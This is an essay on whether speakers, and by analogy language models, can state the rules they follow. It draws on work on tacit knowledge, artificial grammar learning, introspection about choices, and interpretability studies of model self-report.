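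The dispute is partly about the word "knowledge", and someone who refuses to apply it to the state can still accept that the state exists. For self-reports, the state's insulation matters more than its name. If a rule affects only speaking and understanding, it cannot directly inform a speaker's answer to a question about grammar. That would explain why people can't state their rules, but Evans's example does not establish that every system with a state for each word is insulated in this way, so showing that a system has a rule does not settle whether it can report the rule.

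### Davies's criterion

In 1990 Davies gave a general test for tacit knowledge of a rule, based on common causes. The test concerns transitions from an input to an output, such as hearing a sentence and understanding it. If several transitions share a pattern, Davies asks whether the system contains a mechanism that "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". If it does, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, lists this as the main one of his three constraints:

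- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must represent something.
- **Causal systematicity.** One component must help to produce all the transitions that share the pattern, and must be the common explanation of why they do.
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs must share some physical property that engages this component.

In Evans's language, the shared property could be the shape of the letter *a*, and the common factor would be whatever state makes the speaker understand *a* as a name for John. The list fails the test because understanding each sentence depends on a different state. Davies does not require the system to contain anything like a written rule or to be able to state one.

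Causal systematicity is always relative to a particular pattern. If speakers follow the rule "add z", the pronunciation habit that gives *cats* its s sound should also apply to the endings of *Pat's* and *walks*. If damage to this habit altered all three words, that would be evidence for "add z" over a rule that stores three plural endings. If only plurals changed, the rule with three endings would look more likely. Berko asked children for possessives and verb forms as well as plurals, but her test could not distinguish between the two rules because she recorded only the forms the children produced, not what caused them.

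Wright objected that a common cause might show only that a speaker responds to the form of a word rather than its meaning. This objection is serious for an account of how people know what words mean, but less serious for an account of rules like the plural, which mostly concern form.

### The dispute over the past tense

The regular past tense in English works much like the plural. Its ending sounds like t in *walked*, d in *played* and id in *wanted*. Children often say *went* at first, later say *goed* some of the time, and finally say only *went*. Because they are unlikely to have copied *goed* from adults, many linguists took it as evidence that children have learned a rule.

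In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland produced a similar sequence with a neural network that they had given no such rule. Training adjusted the strengths of the connections between units representing sounds in a verb's present tense and units representing sounds in its past tense. They trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network at first got the irregular verbs right, then began to give some of them regular endings, and later recovered. It also produced correct past tenses for many verbs that were not in its training data.

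No single unit or connection in this network means "add -ed". Each connection affects many verbs, and the ending comes from many connections acting together. The network can therefore behave as if it had a rule, although nobody can point to a part that encodes one.

In a long 1988 criticism, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that the network began to make errors like *goed* because the researchers had suddenly flooded it with regular verbs, which does not happen to children. Some of its other mistakes were unlike anything people say, such as *membled* as the past tense of *mail*. Because it worked from sound alone, it could not produce different past tenses for verbs that sound the same, such as *rang* for *ring* but *wrung* for *wring*, or *flew* for the usual sense of *fly* but *flied out* for a baseball player who hits a fly ball. Pinker and Prince concluded that speakers have a real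 rule for regular verbs, which applies whatever the verb sounds like.

These are good reasons to doubt that Rumelhart and McClelland's network accurately modeled English speakers. They do not show that every network lacks rules, or that a network must contain an explicit rule to handle new verbs. The network's success also does not show that it had no rule in Davies's sense, because a common cause could be spread over many connections.

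Connectionists, who explain the mind in terms of neural networks, have understood the place of rules in different ways. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses an account by Paul Smolensky, which it calls Newtonian. The name suggests a comparison with physics, where Newton's laws describe everyday objects well although the underlying physics is different. On Smolensky's account, a grammar describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but the network has no knowledge of the grammar, explicit or tacit. On an alternative that the article calls "rogue", one part or aspect of the system actually embodies the grammar.

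If the Newtonian account is true of a language model, the model could describe its own grammar only approximately. A correct description would summarise most of what the model does without matching any rule inside it. On the rogue account, the model would contain a matching rule but might still be unable to report it.

Ellis (2005) points out in *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Knowledge of a Second Language* that connectionists and followers of Chomsky agree that knowledge of language is mostly intuitive and not conscious. We therefore cannot tell which account is right from the fact that speakers cannot state their rules.

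### Budding on language models

Davies thought that networks like Rumelhart and McClelland's could not meet his test. These networks represent an input as a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern for a word changes with its context. "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" therefore need not share any exact pattern that represents *coffee*. Davies concluded that the inputs have no common property to engage a common mechanism.

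Budding argues that this demand is too strict for language models. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes that related inputs need only be close to one another, provided the model then processes them similarly. This change is reasonable, but showing that two inputs engage the same mechanism takes evidence from inside the model as well as closeness.

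Her evidence comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They disturbed the model's internal activity until it no longer correctly completed a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Then they restored the original activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the right answer back. The most important parts were in the middle layers. They altered the numbers there so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The model also gave the new location when the prompt was worded differently, and most of its answers about unrelated facts stayed the same.

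Davies's criterion predicts this result if the sentences about the tower have a common cause. A model that had memorised each sentence separately would have changed only its answer to the sentence the researchers edited. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings, and others affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that edits elsewhere in the network could work about as well as edits in the places the tracing method identified.

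Their finding weakens the argument considerably. It shows that one edit can change many answers, but not that those answers originally came from one place. The edit may have overridden whatever the model was doing before. Budding suggests that a common factor might extend over several layers, which would explain why researchers can edit it in more than one place. This is possible, but it can't count as evidence until someone identifies such a factor.

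The experiments also concern facts rather than grammar. Budding treats "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as a semantic rule because it connects many questions with one answer. She says there is fairly robust evidence that language models also represent grammatical rules, but her test case does not include any.

Budding also uses "tacit" in a different sense from most of the philosophers above. A speaker's grammar is tacit because the speaker cannot state it. A language model can easily state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but Budding calls this knowledge tacit because a researcher cannot simply read it off the network's numbers. So her argument, if it succeeds, shows how we might find out whether language models have rules at all, but not that they have rules they cannot report.

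### Finding a rule inside a network

Subject-verb agreement would make a better test case. English speakers say *the key to the cabinets is*, not *the key to the cabinets are*, because the verb agrees with *key*, even though *cabinets* is closer. A model that chooses the right verb form after thousands of nouns, including invented ones, has learned more than a list. But this evidence is behavioural, and it fits several accounts of what happens inside the model.

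Researchers would next look for an internal state that differs between singular and plural subjects. Even if they can tell from this state whether the subject is plural, the model may not use it to choose the verb. They can test this by copying the state from a sentence about *keys* into one about *key*. If the model uses the state, the verb should change from *is* to *are*. They can find candidate states with attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effects of many such substitutions.

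Such a state would show how the model keeps track of the subject, but the rule is whatever turns this information into the right verb. Davies's criterion requires the same mechanism to do this for many different nouns and verbs. If researchers disable that mechanism, agreement should fail across all of them, while the model's choice of tense and vocabulary stays much the same. This result would be stronger evidence than a successful edit, because it would show that the model was already relying on the mechanism. But a network may contain a backup, so if agreement survived one such test, that would not prove there is no common mechanism.

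Researchers could also train the model to reverse agreement for a few nouns, so that it writes *the key are*, and see whether the change spreads to nouns outside the training set. If it does, they would still need to check that the training had altered the original mechanism rather than added a new one that overrides it.

If the model passes these tests, it has a rule to report. Researchers could then test whether its report depends on that rule by altering the mechanism behind it and asking the model which verb form it uses after a singular subject. A model that now writes *the key are* but still gives the textbook rule is not reporting the rule it follows. If the researchers find only a separate disposition for each noun, the textbook rule may still accurately summarise the model's behaviour, but no single rule inside the model could cause its report.

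## How much people can report of what they have learned

It is hard to test whether native speakers can state the grammatical rules they apply. Most adults have had grammar lessons, so they may be repeating a rule they learned at school, and no researcher knows every sentence a speaker has heard. Psychologists avoid both problems by inventing small grammars and teaching them in the laboratory. Early results suggested that people can learn rules without being able to state them. Critics replied that people in these experiments learn something much simpler than the rules, and that they can report it.

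### Reber's artificial grammar

Grammars like Chomsky's seemed so complex that some researchers thought no child could learn one, and that part of it must be inborn. *Implicit learning 50 years on* describes another approach, which was to study how people learn simplified grammars in the laboratory. The American psychologist Arthur Reber published the best-known of these experiments in 1967.

Reber's grammar was a diagram of points and arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down each letter on the way produces a grammatical string. Later researchers often used a diagram with the letters M, R, T, V and X. Its grammatical strings include VXM, VXVT and MTTVRX, but not MVRTR.

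The experiment had three steps:

1. Students memorised grammatical strings. Reber presented this as a memory task and did not mention rules.
2. He then told them that the strings followed rules, but not what the rules were.
3. He showed them new strings, some of which broke the rules, and asked them to say which were grammatical.

The students judged about 79% of the strings correctly, when guessing would have given 50%, but they could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar, and he called this implicit learning. If he was right, the students resembled native speakers, who are also much better at judging sentences than at stating the rules of their language.

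### Learning pairs of letters

In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues gave people the same kind of task but also asked them to underline the part of each test string that made it seem grammatical, or cross out the part that made it seem ungrammatical. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, report that these marks predicted people's judgments and left no significant part of them unexplained. Dulany and colleagues concluded that people consciously use many small, imperfect rules instead of one unconscious grammar.

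The marks do not show what the small rules are. Someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never allowed, that it cannot come fourth, or that it cannot follow R. The crossed-out letter also may not be the reason for the judgment, because a person who rejects a string because it feels wrong still has to cross something out, and may choose a letter only afterward.

Perruchet and Pacteau proposed that people mostly learn which letters can stand next to each other. The strings their students studied contained 14 of the 25 possible pairs: MT, MV, RM, RR, RX, TT, TV, VR, VT, VX, XM, XR, XT and XV. A student who remembered all 14 could reject any new string that contained another pair.

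| New string | Its pairs | Unfamiliar pair | Student's judgment | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTVT | MT, TV, VT | none | grammatical | yes |
| VXRM | VX, XR, RM | none | grammatical | yes |
| MXVT | MX, XV, VT | MX | ungrammatical | yes |
| VXXV | VX, XX, XV | XX | ungrammatical | yes |
| VRX | VR, RX | none | grammatical | no |

The student gets VRX wrong because the grammar allows VR later in a string, as in MVRXM, but not at the beginning. Real students also forget pairs. RM occurred only once in the study strings, and a student who had forgotten it would also reject VXRM and get only three of the five answers right. Such a student knows nothing about the diagram and would have little to say about "the rules of the grammar", but she might readily say that she had never seen M followed by X.

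Perruchet and Pacteau tested this idea in three experiments with 264 psychology students. In one of them, 59 students studied twenty grammatical strings for ten minutes, while another 30 studied only a list of letter pairs taken from those strings. When both groups judged complete strings, those who had studied strings got about 62% right and those who had studied pairs got 57%. But 16 of the 100 test strings were ungrammatical only because of their first letter, and a list of pairs doesn't show which letters can come first. On the other 84, the string group scored 59% and the pair group 61%.

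This result shows that people can reach the usual score without knowing anything about the diagram, but not that those who studied strings relied on pairs. The researchers also gave the pair group some help by telling them that half the test strings contained only pairs from their list. The other students had to work out for themselves what to look for.

Another experiment tested what students learn from complete strings. Some ungrammatical test strings contained a forbidden pair (MXVT), and others contained only permitted pairs but had one in the wrong place (VRX). Perruchet and Pacteau took the percentage of ungrammatical strings that students correctly rejected and subtracted the percentage of grammatical strings they wrongly rejected, so guessing would score zero. The students scored about 20 on strings with forbidden pairs and 7 on strings with misplaced pairs. Students who had studied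 the same letters in scrambled order scored close to zero on both.

The score of 7 is small but reliably above zero, so students learned something about position as well. Most of this knowledge of position seems to have been about the beginnings of strings. The students may have had some knowledge of structure, though much less than Reber had claimed.

In the remaining experiment, 58 students studied the strings and then rated all 25 pairs on a six-point scale, from certain they had not seen the pair to certain they had. They gave an average of 4.4 to pairs that had occurred and 3.3 to those that had not. Perruchet and Pacteau used these ratings to simulate a student who rejects any string with an unrecognised pair. On the test from the first experiment, the simulated score was 18.9, and the real students had scored 17.2. The scores are close, but the ratings and the real judgments came from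 different students, and the researchers adjusted the cut-off for "unrecognised" to suit each person's ratings. The simulation shows that conscious knowledge of pairs could be enough to produce the average score, but it does not show that each student's judgments came from that knowledge.

A 1977 experiment by Reber and Lewis seemed to count against an explanation based on letter pairs, because it suggested that people knew the grammar better than the examples they had studied. Reber and Lewis asked people who had studied grammatical strings to solve anagrams by putting scrambled letters into a grammatical order. The frequencies of letter pairs in their solutions correlated at 0.72 with the frequencies in all the strings the grammar could produce, but at only 0.04 with those in the strings they had studied.

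Perruchet and Pacteau replied that the anagrams came from the strings that people had not studied. The letters in these anagrams therefore made people more likely to form pairs that were common in the grammar as a whole but rare in the study set. In a later experiment, described in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, people who had studied only a list of pairs produced the same pattern of correlations. They could not have abstracted the grammar from such a list, so the correlations are not evidence that Reber's students abstracted it.

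### Asking the right question

In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John set out two conditions that a study must meet before people's failure to report what they have learned counts as evidence of unconscious knowledge. The information criterion requires researchers to ask about the knowledge that people actually use. The sensitivity criterion requires questions that draw out everything relevant that people are aware of.

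Reber's experiment has two problems. If students judged strings by their pairs of letters, they had never learned the grammar rules they were asked to describe. A general request to describe the rules is also a weak test, because people may leave out fragments they only half remember or do not think of as rules. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's assessments of isolated parts of strings could account for how well they classified whole strings, but the rules they described freely could not.

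A drawback of more sensitive questions is that people can answer them by feeling alone. A student who rates MX as unfamiliar may only feel that it looks odd, in which case she is making another judgment, about a shorter string, rather than stating something she has learned. The critics showed that people have conscious access to the pieces their judgments could depend on, but not that people can describe how they use those pieces, for example by saying "I reject any string with a pair I don't recognise".

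The information criterion also applies to natural grammar. A child who said that she makes plurals by adding a z would seem wrong, but that may be the rule she follows, as Berko suggested. To tell whether a report is wrong, we first need to know which rule the speaker follows. In experiments with letter strings, researchers can control what people see and test one kind of knowledge at a time, which is much harder with a first language.

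### Learning sound patterns

In *Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning*, Moreton and Pertsova (2024) used invented words, which are more like language than strings of letters are. They taught people sound patterns in these words and then asked them how they had gone about learning the patterns. They published five experiments with 671 valid participants. An earlier manuscript of the same title (2020) describes nine experiments and 1,337 questionnaires, some of them from people whose data the researchers later excluded.

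In the first experiment, 137 people learned the grammatical gender of nouns in an artificial language. The gender depended on one feature of the sound. For example, feminine nouns might have two syllables and masculine nouns three. Some people heard only nouns of one gender. Others chose between two nouns and heard a bell when they were right and a sad trumpet when they were wrong. Everyone then chose one word from each of 32 pairs of new words, without feedback, and answered a questionnaire about what they had done and what rule, if any, they had used.

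The training with feedback encouraged people to look for a rule, and 30 of the 63 people who received it stated a correct or nearly correct one. So did 20 of the 74 who had heard words of only one gender, although the researchers had designed that training to discourage people from looking for a rule. Some people described the sounds in their own terms. One called consonants like p, t and d "harsher", and another noticed that all the words used sounds "made with the lips and front of the mouth". Others listed letters, even though they had only heard the words.

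The researchers chose three features they expected to be easy to put into words and three they expected to be hard, but their predictions were poor. The table gives the share of people who said they had looked for a rule and then stated it correctly or almost correctly.

| Feature that determined gender | Expected to be | Stated the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three syllables | easy | 59% |
| Stress on the first or second syllable | easy | 62% |
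| Consonants all the same or all different | easy | 21% |
| Vowel made at the front or back of the mouth | hard | 29% |
| Consonants like s and v, or like t and b | hard | 56% |
| Consonants made with the lips or the tongue tip | hard | 62% |

People who stated the right rule almost always followed it. In Moreton and Pertsova's statistical model, their expected score on new words was about 98%. People who stated no rule or a wrong one still did better than chance, with expected scores of about 66% after training with feedback and 75% after training without it. Of the 48 people who got every test item right, 35 had stated a correct or nearly correct rule. The other 13 may have known the rule but not written it down, or they may have been unable to state it.

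The two groups also learned differently. Moreton and Pertsova looked at people trained with feedback who eventually gave sixteen correct answers in a row. Just before their last mistake, those who could state the rule were getting only about 62% right, according to the model, while the others were already getting 81%. The first group's scores therefore jumped when they found the rule, while the others improved gradually. On new words, those who had stated the rule still did well, but the others' scores fell sharply. Some of the others had probably memorised the training words.

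People who stated the correct rule also answered roughly a tenth faster after their last mistake than before it, even when the researchers allowed for the effect of practice. The others did not speed up in this way. Moreton and Pertsova suggest that someone who knows the rule needs to hear only one of the two words to choose between them.

These measurements give some reason to think that the reports were grounded as well as faithful. If people had worked out the rule only when they read the questionnaire, we would not expect their accuracy and speed to have changed suddenly during training. But these changes are less dependable than the link between stating a rule and following it. In eight of the manuscript's nine experiments, people who stated better rules did better on new words, though in one of the eight the researchers could test this only for people trained to compare right and wrong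 examples. The sudden improvement in accuracy appeared in three experiments and the change in speed in two, all with rules that depended on one feature. Neither effect appeared when the rule combined two or three features. People may find such rules a piece at a time, which would spread the improvement over many trials.

People in these experiments could therefore learn the same pattern in different ways. Those who tested one guess after another could state the rule because they had already put it into words. Others had apparently picked up a feeling for the words. In *In Support of Phonological Bias in Implicit Learning*, Pertsova and Becker found that learners who could not state the correct rule still did better than chance when the pattern depended on sound, but not when it depended on meaning. The English plural depends on sound, and children learn it without anyone asking them to look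 for a rule, so they probably learn it by feel and can report little about it.

### What speakers say about their own speech

Native speakers have had a lifetime of practice, compared with minutes for laboratory learners, but this does not make them good at describing how they talk. In the 1960s, the American linguist William Labov studied how New Yorkers pronounced the r in words like *car* and *fourth*. They often dropped it, though pronouncing it had become a mark of prestige. Labov gave people several pronunciations of a word and asked which one they normally used. Many who usually dropped the r in recorded interviews said that they pronounced it, because they were reporting how they thought they should speak.

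Peter Trudgill used a similar test in the English city of Norwich, where many people pronounce *tune* as "toon". Women often claimed to use more standard pronunciations than they did on tape, while men were more likely to claim less standard ones than they used. Trudgill suggested that working-class speech had its own prestige among men, though few would openly admit it. So the errors lean towards a way of speaking that the person values, which is not always the official standard.

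These people only had to recognise their own pronunciation among a few examples, not state a rule, and many got it wrong. Even a speaker's judgment can be a bad guide to what they say. Labov also described people in Philadelphia who used *anymore* to mean "nowadays", as in "Gas is expensive anymore", but rejected such sentences when he asked about them. A linguist who relied only on their judgments would have left this use out of the speakers' grammar.

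Lévi-Strauss's remarks about norms fit these results well. When a community has strong opinions about a form, its members tend to give the opinion when someone asks about their usage. Saying *dogs* with a z sound carries no prestige or stigma, so people fail to state the rule for plurals because they have never had a reason to notice it, not because of social pressure.

Researchers also need to check that a speaker has the rule at all. The linguist Ewa Dąbrowska has argued that native speakers of the same language differ in the grammar they know. She and James Street asked English speakers to match sentences to pictures. Some sentences were passive, and others were like "Every basket has a dog in it", which can be true of a picture that also shows a dog outside the baskets. University graduates made almost no mistakes. Speakers with little formal education understood simple active sentences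 well but made many more mistakes on the others, especially those with *every*. When some of those who had done badly received a short lesson on the construction, they improved greatly, so inattention is unlikely to explain their earlier mistakes.

If Dąbrowska is right that native speakers differ in their grammars, some people who misstate a rule of English are describing their own grammar correctly. A person who misreads "Every basket has a dog in it" and describes its meaning wrongly may be one of them. Researchers should therefore compare each person's report with that person's own speech, not with the grammar of an average speaker or a textbook.

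### Reasons for choices

Psychologists have also asked people to explain choices that have nothing to do with grammar. In the most influential work on this, a 1977 article, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings on a table and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

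Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked to explain a choice give a plausible theory about why anyone would make it. As evidence, they compared people's reports with the guesses of outsiders. In one study, students read a job applicant's file and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied the file, so that in some versions she was attractive, or had spilled coffee during her interview. The students then said how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how much such facts would matter. The two sets of answers were very similar, but neither matched the measured effects, except for ratings of the applicant's intelligence.

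The comparison with outsiders was a good idea, because a report that anyone could have guessed is no evidence of privileged access. But the students in the job-applicant study had a difficult task. Each had read only one version of the file, so to know the effect of the spilled coffee they would have had to know what they would have thought without it, and not just what had gone through their minds.

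Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people can report the weights they give to different considerations. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers then asked how much the person had cared about each attribute, and compared the answers with weights they had estimated from the choices.

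The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in the study of films. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's reports rose and fell exactly in step with the estimated weights. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, as had a smaller number of people in the film study. Without these people, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Decision scientists who heard a description of the studies of homes had predicted an average of 0.44, and only 3 of the 147 predicted 0.80 or higher.

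Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, under stricter conditions. They showed each observer all the choices that one person had made and paid the observer for accuracy. Observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better, with an average correlation that was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Only the observers were paid for accuracy, so they did not do worse for lack of motivation.

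This is much better evidence of privileged access than a high correlation alone, though not conclusive. People might have remembered earlier decisions about where to live, or had a theory about themselves that a stranger would not share, such as "I hate small rooms". If so, people with more experience of renting should have given better reports, but they did not. Observers who resembled the decider in traits such as age and background were no more accurate than others. Morris and colleagues conclude that people plausibly know their weights through introspection, but accept that they have not ruled out every alternative.

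People were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. A person might add up all nine, count how many favour each option, or look only at the most important one. The researchers described such methods in plain language and asked people which they had used. Only 35% to 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17% for random guessing. Someone may therefore know that size mattered more to her than traffic and still be wrong about how she combined them to make a choice. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the tests of attention, reasoning or self-reflection that the researchers tried predicted who would do well.

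### When people can report a rule

Human psychology therefore offers two precedents for a system that is asked about a rule it follows. People apply some rules reliably but cannot state them, as with the plural. In other cases, they can say fairly accurately what their choices depend on, and more accurately than someone who has watched them choose. Which precedent fits depends on the kind of rule and how people came to use it.

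Vocabulary explains part of the difference, since everyone has words for size and traffic but few people have one for voiceless consonants. It cannot explain all of it, because people in Moreton and Pertsova's experiments invented words for features they had noticed. Reporting that all the consonants were the same takes no special vocabulary, yet only about a fifth of those looking for a rule could do it. The shoppers who chose stockings also knew the words *left* and *right*, but did not report that position affected their choice.

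A more important difference is whether people treat a factor as a reason while they are choosing. Someone who wants a large home looks for size in the table and may reject a home because of it. She can also use this preference to advise a friend or plan a budget, so it behaves like a belief in Stich's sense. The position of stockings affects which ones people choose, but they don't treat it as a reason. Similarly, people pronounce the plural in *cats* correctly without first thinking "this noun ends in a voiceless consonant." People who learned a sound pattern by testing guesses had treated the relevant sound as a reason, and they could report it.

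How much people can report also depends on how they are asked, so the two precedents may differ less than they seem to. Reber asked people to describe the rules of a grammar in their own words. Morris and colleagues told people in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it, and then asked about each attribute by name. They also asked people to describe their choices in their own words but did not analyse the answers, so we don't know how accurate people would have been without a list. Students trained the way Reber's were do better when researchers ask about one pair of letters at a time, just as Ayliff's students identified more rules of English when they could choose from a list.

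Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help distinguish between these explanations. It would use subtle visual cues, which can change how people weigh attributes in ways they would find hard to guess in advance. If people could report the change in their weighting, they would have to be detecting it somehow, since neither common sense nor a theory about themselves would predict it. If their choices changed but their reports did not, they would have missed an influence on their choices, as the shoppers did, even though they had been consciously comparing the attributes.

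## The argument from speakers to language models

People follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and it is tempting to infer that language models cannot state their own rules either. The inference has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Speakers apply grammatical rules.
2. They cannot state these rules.
3. They cannot state them because of the way they hold them.
4. Language models hold their decision rules in the same way.
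5. So language models will be unable to report their decision rules.

The argument depends heavily on the words "in the same way", because a model's rules could resemble a speaker's in many respects but lack the feature that prevents speakers from reporting theirs. We therefore need to know why speakers can't state their rules. There are at least four explanations, and they lead to different expectations about models.

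### Speakers and their rules

The best evidence that speakers apply rules is that they extend patterns to new words, as the children in Berko's study did when they said *wugs*. The most serious objection to arguing from speakers to language models is Devitt's view that speakers have no internal description of the rules. If he is right, their failure to report the rules is weak evidence about a system that does have such a description.

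It is too strong to say that speakers cannot state their rules. The main evidence for that claim comes from the tests by Green and Hecht and by Ayliff, in which native speakers did state some rules. Many people could also describe a sound pattern they had learned in the laboratory, or report what mattered to them in choosing a home.

A more defensible premise is that people often cannot state rules they unintentionally learned from examples. This premise supports only the weaker conclusion that models will often fail to report rules of this kind.

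### A rule closed to the part that talks

Perhaps the mind stores the rule where only speaking and understanding can use it, as Evans thought. Stich's linguist, who denies a rule that she follows, is an extreme case. A speaker may know that *dog* ends in a g and that she pronounced *dogs* with a z, but have no access to the step that connects them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly suggests that people may be able to report information involved in their thinking without having access to the process behind it.

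This explanation works well for the plural but less well for Moreton and Pertsova's experiments. Some participants could state a sound pattern, while others who had apparently learned the same pattern could not. If something made the pattern inaccessible to them, it must have depended on how each person learned the pattern, not just on the kind of rule.

In a language model, a single network both applies the rule and answers questions about it, so it is less obvious which part could be closed off from the rest. But a network computes in layers, each working on the results of the one before. If a rule takes effect in a late layer, the layers that would put it into words may come earlier and so have no access to it.

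Atkinson and colleagues found some evidence of this in the models they had trained to choose washing machines and other goods. A 40-layer model reported its weights badly when they trained all its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports were much better, and its choices still followed the weights well. They suggest that a model can report a preference accurately only if the preference lies early enough in the network for existing verbal mechanisms to use it.

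*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers interfered with a model's internal activity and asked it whether anything had changed. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer in every trial the researchers could score, so its answers didn't indicate whether they had interfered. But the model was less confident in that answer when they had. Given one real and one sham intervention, an observer using only the model's confidence could tell which was which about 65% of the time. Information about the interference was therefore present in the model and affected its confidence without changing its answer. Because the experiments tested sudden disturbances rather than rules the model follows, they show only that a model can contain information that it doesn't report when asked.

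If a model's rules are inaccessible in this way, simplifying them should not make them easier to report. A larger model should do better only if its size happens to give the parts that produce answers access to the rules. Training in self-report should help only if it creates that access. Otherwise, the model would just learn to give more plausible answers.

### A rule that words do not capture

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One possible reason is that some knowledge has a form that words cannot convey. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that no number of if-then rules can capture knowledge in which many variables continuously affect one another. It contrasts this view with that of Harry Collins, who thinks we could in principle write down the physics of riding a bicycle, but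 nobody could calculate fast enough to use it while riding.

This explanation is unconvincing for the plural, because the rule takes only three lines to state. It is more plausible for adjective order, which depends partly on how subjective each adjective is, and subjectivity is a matter of degree. But Scontras and colleagues put much of that pattern into one sentence, and words can describe continuous relations, as in "noise counts twice as much as price".

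*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers gave language models examples of experts' behaviour, and the models expressed the patterns they found as concrete steps that novices could learn. So an observer can sometimes state a rule that the person following it cannot.

A weaker version of the explanation is consistent with this objection. In this version, words can capture the rule, but nothing in the speaker's mind converts the stored form into words. Budding makes a related distinction for neural networks. Researchers may be able to describe a rule that a network has learned, such as subject-verb agreement, once they have found it. But the structures that guide a network's behaviour might instead have no meaningful description, even in principle.

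If the form of the rule is the obstacle, a model should find simple rules much easier to report than rules with many interacting parts. Larger models should do little better, and could do worse if they learn more intricate rules. Training in self-report should produce good descriptions of simple rules and approximations of complicated ones.

### Missing vocabulary and practice

A more ordinary explanation is that most people do not know the terms of grammar and have never practised using them. This would explain why Ayliff's students did better with a list of rules, and why Green and Hecht's German students, who had learned English in classrooms, could state most of the rules. If this is the whole explanation, the third premise is false, because speakers cannot state their rules for lack of education and not because of how they hold them.

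However, lessons may teach people the rule itself and not how to find it in their own speech. The German students could have stated the rules in their textbooks whether or not they followed them.

If this explanation is right, language models should be able to report the rules they follow. A model that has learned from grammar books has the vocabulary, and a larger model should have more of it. The complexity of a rule should therefore matter less for models than for people who lack the right terms. But models have had little practice at describing themselves, because little of the text they learned from describes their own workings. Some training in self-report should therefore greatly improve their reports, even on rules that the training did not cover.

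Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried training of this kind. They took patterns in the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-8B and used existing methods to find what kind of text produced each one. Then they fine-tuned models to describe the patterns, for example as "city names", and tested the models on patterns left out of the training. Another language model compared the answers with reference descriptions.

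| Method or model giving the descriptions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to describe its own patterns | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative, with the same training | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, with the same training | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative, with the same training | 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers connected it |
| Reusing the description of the most similar training pattern | 59 |
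| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40 |

The training clearly helped. Li and colleagues attribute part of the result to privileged access, because the model generally described its own patterns better than a different model did. But a closely related model did just as well, so the advantage may come from similar internal structure rather than special access to itself. The researchers also selected each pattern and fed it to the model, and describing a supplied pattern is easier than finding the rule behind one's own choice. In another of their tasks, models learned to predict whether removing part of a prompt, such as a hint, would change the answer, which is closer to reporting a decision rule.

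### No single rule

Speakers may be unable to state the rule because they don't have one. A speaker could form plurals from many overlapping associations, as Rumelhart and McClelland's network did with past tenses, or from many small rules, as Dulany thought people did with strings of letters. The rule in a grammar book would then describe what she does without causing it. This explanation contradicts the first premise, but it still predicts that speakers will fail to state the rule. The main evidence against it is that some patterns are very regular, such as the plurals that the children in Berko's study gave to *lun* and *kra*.

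*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a similar explanation of why a model's written reasoning may not match what happens inside it. The model may reach an answer by several routes at once and describe only one of them. Asked for the square root of 144, it might retrieve the memorized fact that 12 times 12 is 144, calculate the root, and match the question to similar problems at the same time. If researchers block one route, another can still produce the answer. Most of the evidence comes from smaller models, but the paper predicts the same problem in larger ones because they share the same basic architecture.

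If this explanation is right, making a model larger should not by itself make it better at reporting its rules. A simple rule would be easier to report only if the model learned to apply it with a single mechanism. Training in self-report could teach the model to summarise its behaviour accurately, but no single internal state would cause both the report and the behaviour.

### Comparing the predictions

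| Why speakers fail | Would a larger model report better? | Would a simpler rule help? | Would training in self-report help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is closed to the part that talks | Only if size brings the rule within reach | No | Only if it creates a connection |
| Words do not capture the rule | Little | Yes, greatly | Mainly with simple rules |
| Speakers lack vocabulary and practice | Yes | Little | Yes, and the benefit should carry over to new rules |
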